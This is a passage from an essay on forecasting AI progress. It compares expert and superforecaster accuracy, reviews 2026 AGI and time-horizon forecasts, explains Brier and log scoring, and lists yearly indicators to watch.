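| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
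| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters expected far more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. The rule was hard to beat partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

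This gives some support to starting from a trend, though only over about three years. The four AI results also reflect the same burst of progress in language models, so they are not four independent failures. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The institute has since set up a panel that it surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, within a year of the report. If the experts thought the event equally likely in every year, their forecast implied only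 about a 6% chance of it happening in the first.

Murphy and colleagues also found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A probability distribution based on the panel has to include both. The two variances add, so the pooled standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert.

The panel's most recent AGI forecast comes from a survey in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming such agreement, the experts'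 median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Multiplying by the 80% gives experts' overall chance of AGI as roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches one half in the late 2050s, not in 2050.

The same survey asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026 and every 29 to 39 months after that. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert expected such a sharp slowdown, but the panel clearly leaned towards one. Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which was nearly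 the median forecast for the end of 2026.

AI systems may soon make such surveys cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a summer 2026 tournament by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents and skilled people are now also statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. A planner could ask an AI forecaster thousands of conditional questions and repeat them every month. But the tournament and the benchmark use questions that resolve soon, so they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2036.

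### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours. The forecast is unusually well documented, but it still can't be scored cleanly. Cotra estimated that the long-run trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours, and went higher because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which makes that forecast look right and Cotra's March revision to over 100 hours look wrong.

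That may be wrong. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include more open-ended work, where models are weakest. If the change of tasks lowered horizons by a factor of 3.7, an agent with a 100-hour horizon on the old tasks would have a 27-hour horizon on the new ones. METR's January revision had already changed some horizons by more than half, so a factor of 3.7 would be large but not absurd for a bigger change.

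Testing the newest models on the old tasks wouldn't resolve this, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. Cotra's March guess was explicitly about what METR would find if it could still measure horizons on similar software tasks. METR couldn't, so there is no result to compare her guess with.

Forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by December the 50% horizon would be years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That forecast and METR's figure of 27 hours could both be right about the same AI systems.

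In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave an average chance of only around 60% that a question about the time horizon at the end of 2026 would have an unambiguous answer. Assuming it did, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours.

### Writing a forecast that survives a new test

A forecast should specify who decides the outcome and from which document. For instance, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a press report that the best models can do tasks of about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. That horizon exceeds the 32 hours in the staff poll, but METR's figure of 27 hours does not.

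The forecast should also include a rule in case the test changes. One rule is to convert new results to the old scale using models tested on both versions, and to cancel the question if there are fewer than five such models. The forecaster can add a separate probability that the question will be cancelled.

ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times are much more reliable than its time horizons, so forecasting growth is safer than forecasting a level. For example, a forecaster could ask whether the best public model of December 2027 will have at least three times the time horizon of the best public model of December 2026, with both tested on the same tasks. That question would remain clear even if METR replaced its tasks in between.

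A forecast about whether AI can do a particular job, which is the safer kind for later years, needs a written standard and someone to judge the result. For example, it might read, "By 31 December 2032, an AI system working without human help will complete, from a written specification, a software project that takes a skilled engineer at least six months. Three named reviewers will decide by majority whether the result meets the specification." The forecaster can ask the reviewers to agree now and choose the project later, from work that people have just finished but not yet published.

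A forecast for 2036 needs intermediate predictions so that it can be scored before then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to add them to someone else's forecast. It credits Anthropic for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but criticizes the company for not defining "powerful AI" precisely or making predictions for the years before. It then defines the term precisely enough that the prediction could be proved wrong, describes the progress that would have to come first, and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

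### Scoring probabilities

The two usual scores for a yes-or-no question are the Brier score and the log score. Let q be the probability the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (q − o)²

log score = −log2(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both. A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 1, whatever happens.

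Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is p but reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when q equals p. A plausible alternative, scoring by the absolute difference between q and o, would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports it can expect a difference of 0.42, but reporting 100% lowers the expected difference to 0.30.

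The Olympiad question shows how the two scores differ. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, which look close. Their log scores are 3.5 and 5.4. The log score separates them more clearly because the gap between two log scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The log score therefore suits ten-year forecasts of AI, where much of the disagreement is about unlikely extremes. However, it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that happens. Proper scores can also help choose between ways of measuring capability. Fithian used a set of them to compare estimates of time horizons.

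Forecasters can use the same ratios in Bayes' rule to revise the weights on the four cases. Suppose the acceleration case gives a 60% chance that time horizons grow at least eightfold in the coming year, and the other three cases each give 20%. If that growth happens, the weight on acceleration rises from 20% to 43%. Otherwise it falls to 11%.

### The spread of forecasts in November 2026

Forecasters who see the same evidence still disagree by decades, and one forecaster's view can change within a year. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

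The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel grants Ord's objection that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields, but thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts while AI developers mostly want recipes that work, which they can find by patiently trying combinations of known ideas. The comparison is weakest on the computing power needed to test an idea. Checking a proof takes little, while testing a training method at full scale may take a large share of a company's chips.

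Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems will improve themselves explosively on a fixed stock of chips within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

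The table adds other forecasts from 2026. They concern different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace all of a company's human researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
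| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as the panel defines it | About 40% by 2050 |

Even the outcome in 2029 will be only weak evidence of whose judgement is better. If an explosion happens, someone who gave it 50% will have assigned the result 2.5 times as much probability as someone who gave it 20%, and if it doesn't, the person who said 20% will have assigned the result 1.6 times as much. Intermediate questions on which the two sides disagree would provide evidence sooner.

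### Signs to check each year

The best signs can be measured the same way every year. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a promising one. METR gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each person one of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI. But METR can repeat it with later models, and comparing the speed-ups between successive years' best models would show whether AI's help with research is growing faster.

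Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners abandon their slower scenarios: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The trend is worth following, although the company defines "leading" itself, and leading work isn't the same as automating it.

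| Sign | Late 2026 | Change to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on METR's fixed research task | 1.8 times between two models | Larger gains each year suggest acceleration |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Over 26% in August | A rise past 50% suggests acceleration; a plateau suggests that human work is still a bottleneck |
| Growth in training compute | About fivefold a year | A fall towards 2.5-fold suggests a slowdown as inputs run short |
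| Models that meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, as tested by Hong | None of six | No progress for several years suggests a stall on real work |
| Ratio of benchmark-based horizons to those in OpenAI's internal work, from Naam | 33 | A growing ratio means that benchmark trends exaggerate progress on real work |
| Time since a new model last beat the best old one on tests with room to improve | Months | Two or more years suggests a stall |

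These signs will become informative at different times. Developers have already ordered most of the chips they will use until 2028, so the stall, slowdown and trend cases predict similar results until then. During that period, the yearly checks will mainly show how likely acceleration is. Evidence that distinguishes a slowdown from a continued trend should arrive around the end of the decade, when the limits on chips and money are due to take effect. Acceleration could happen well before then, so Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs continuously instead of once a year.
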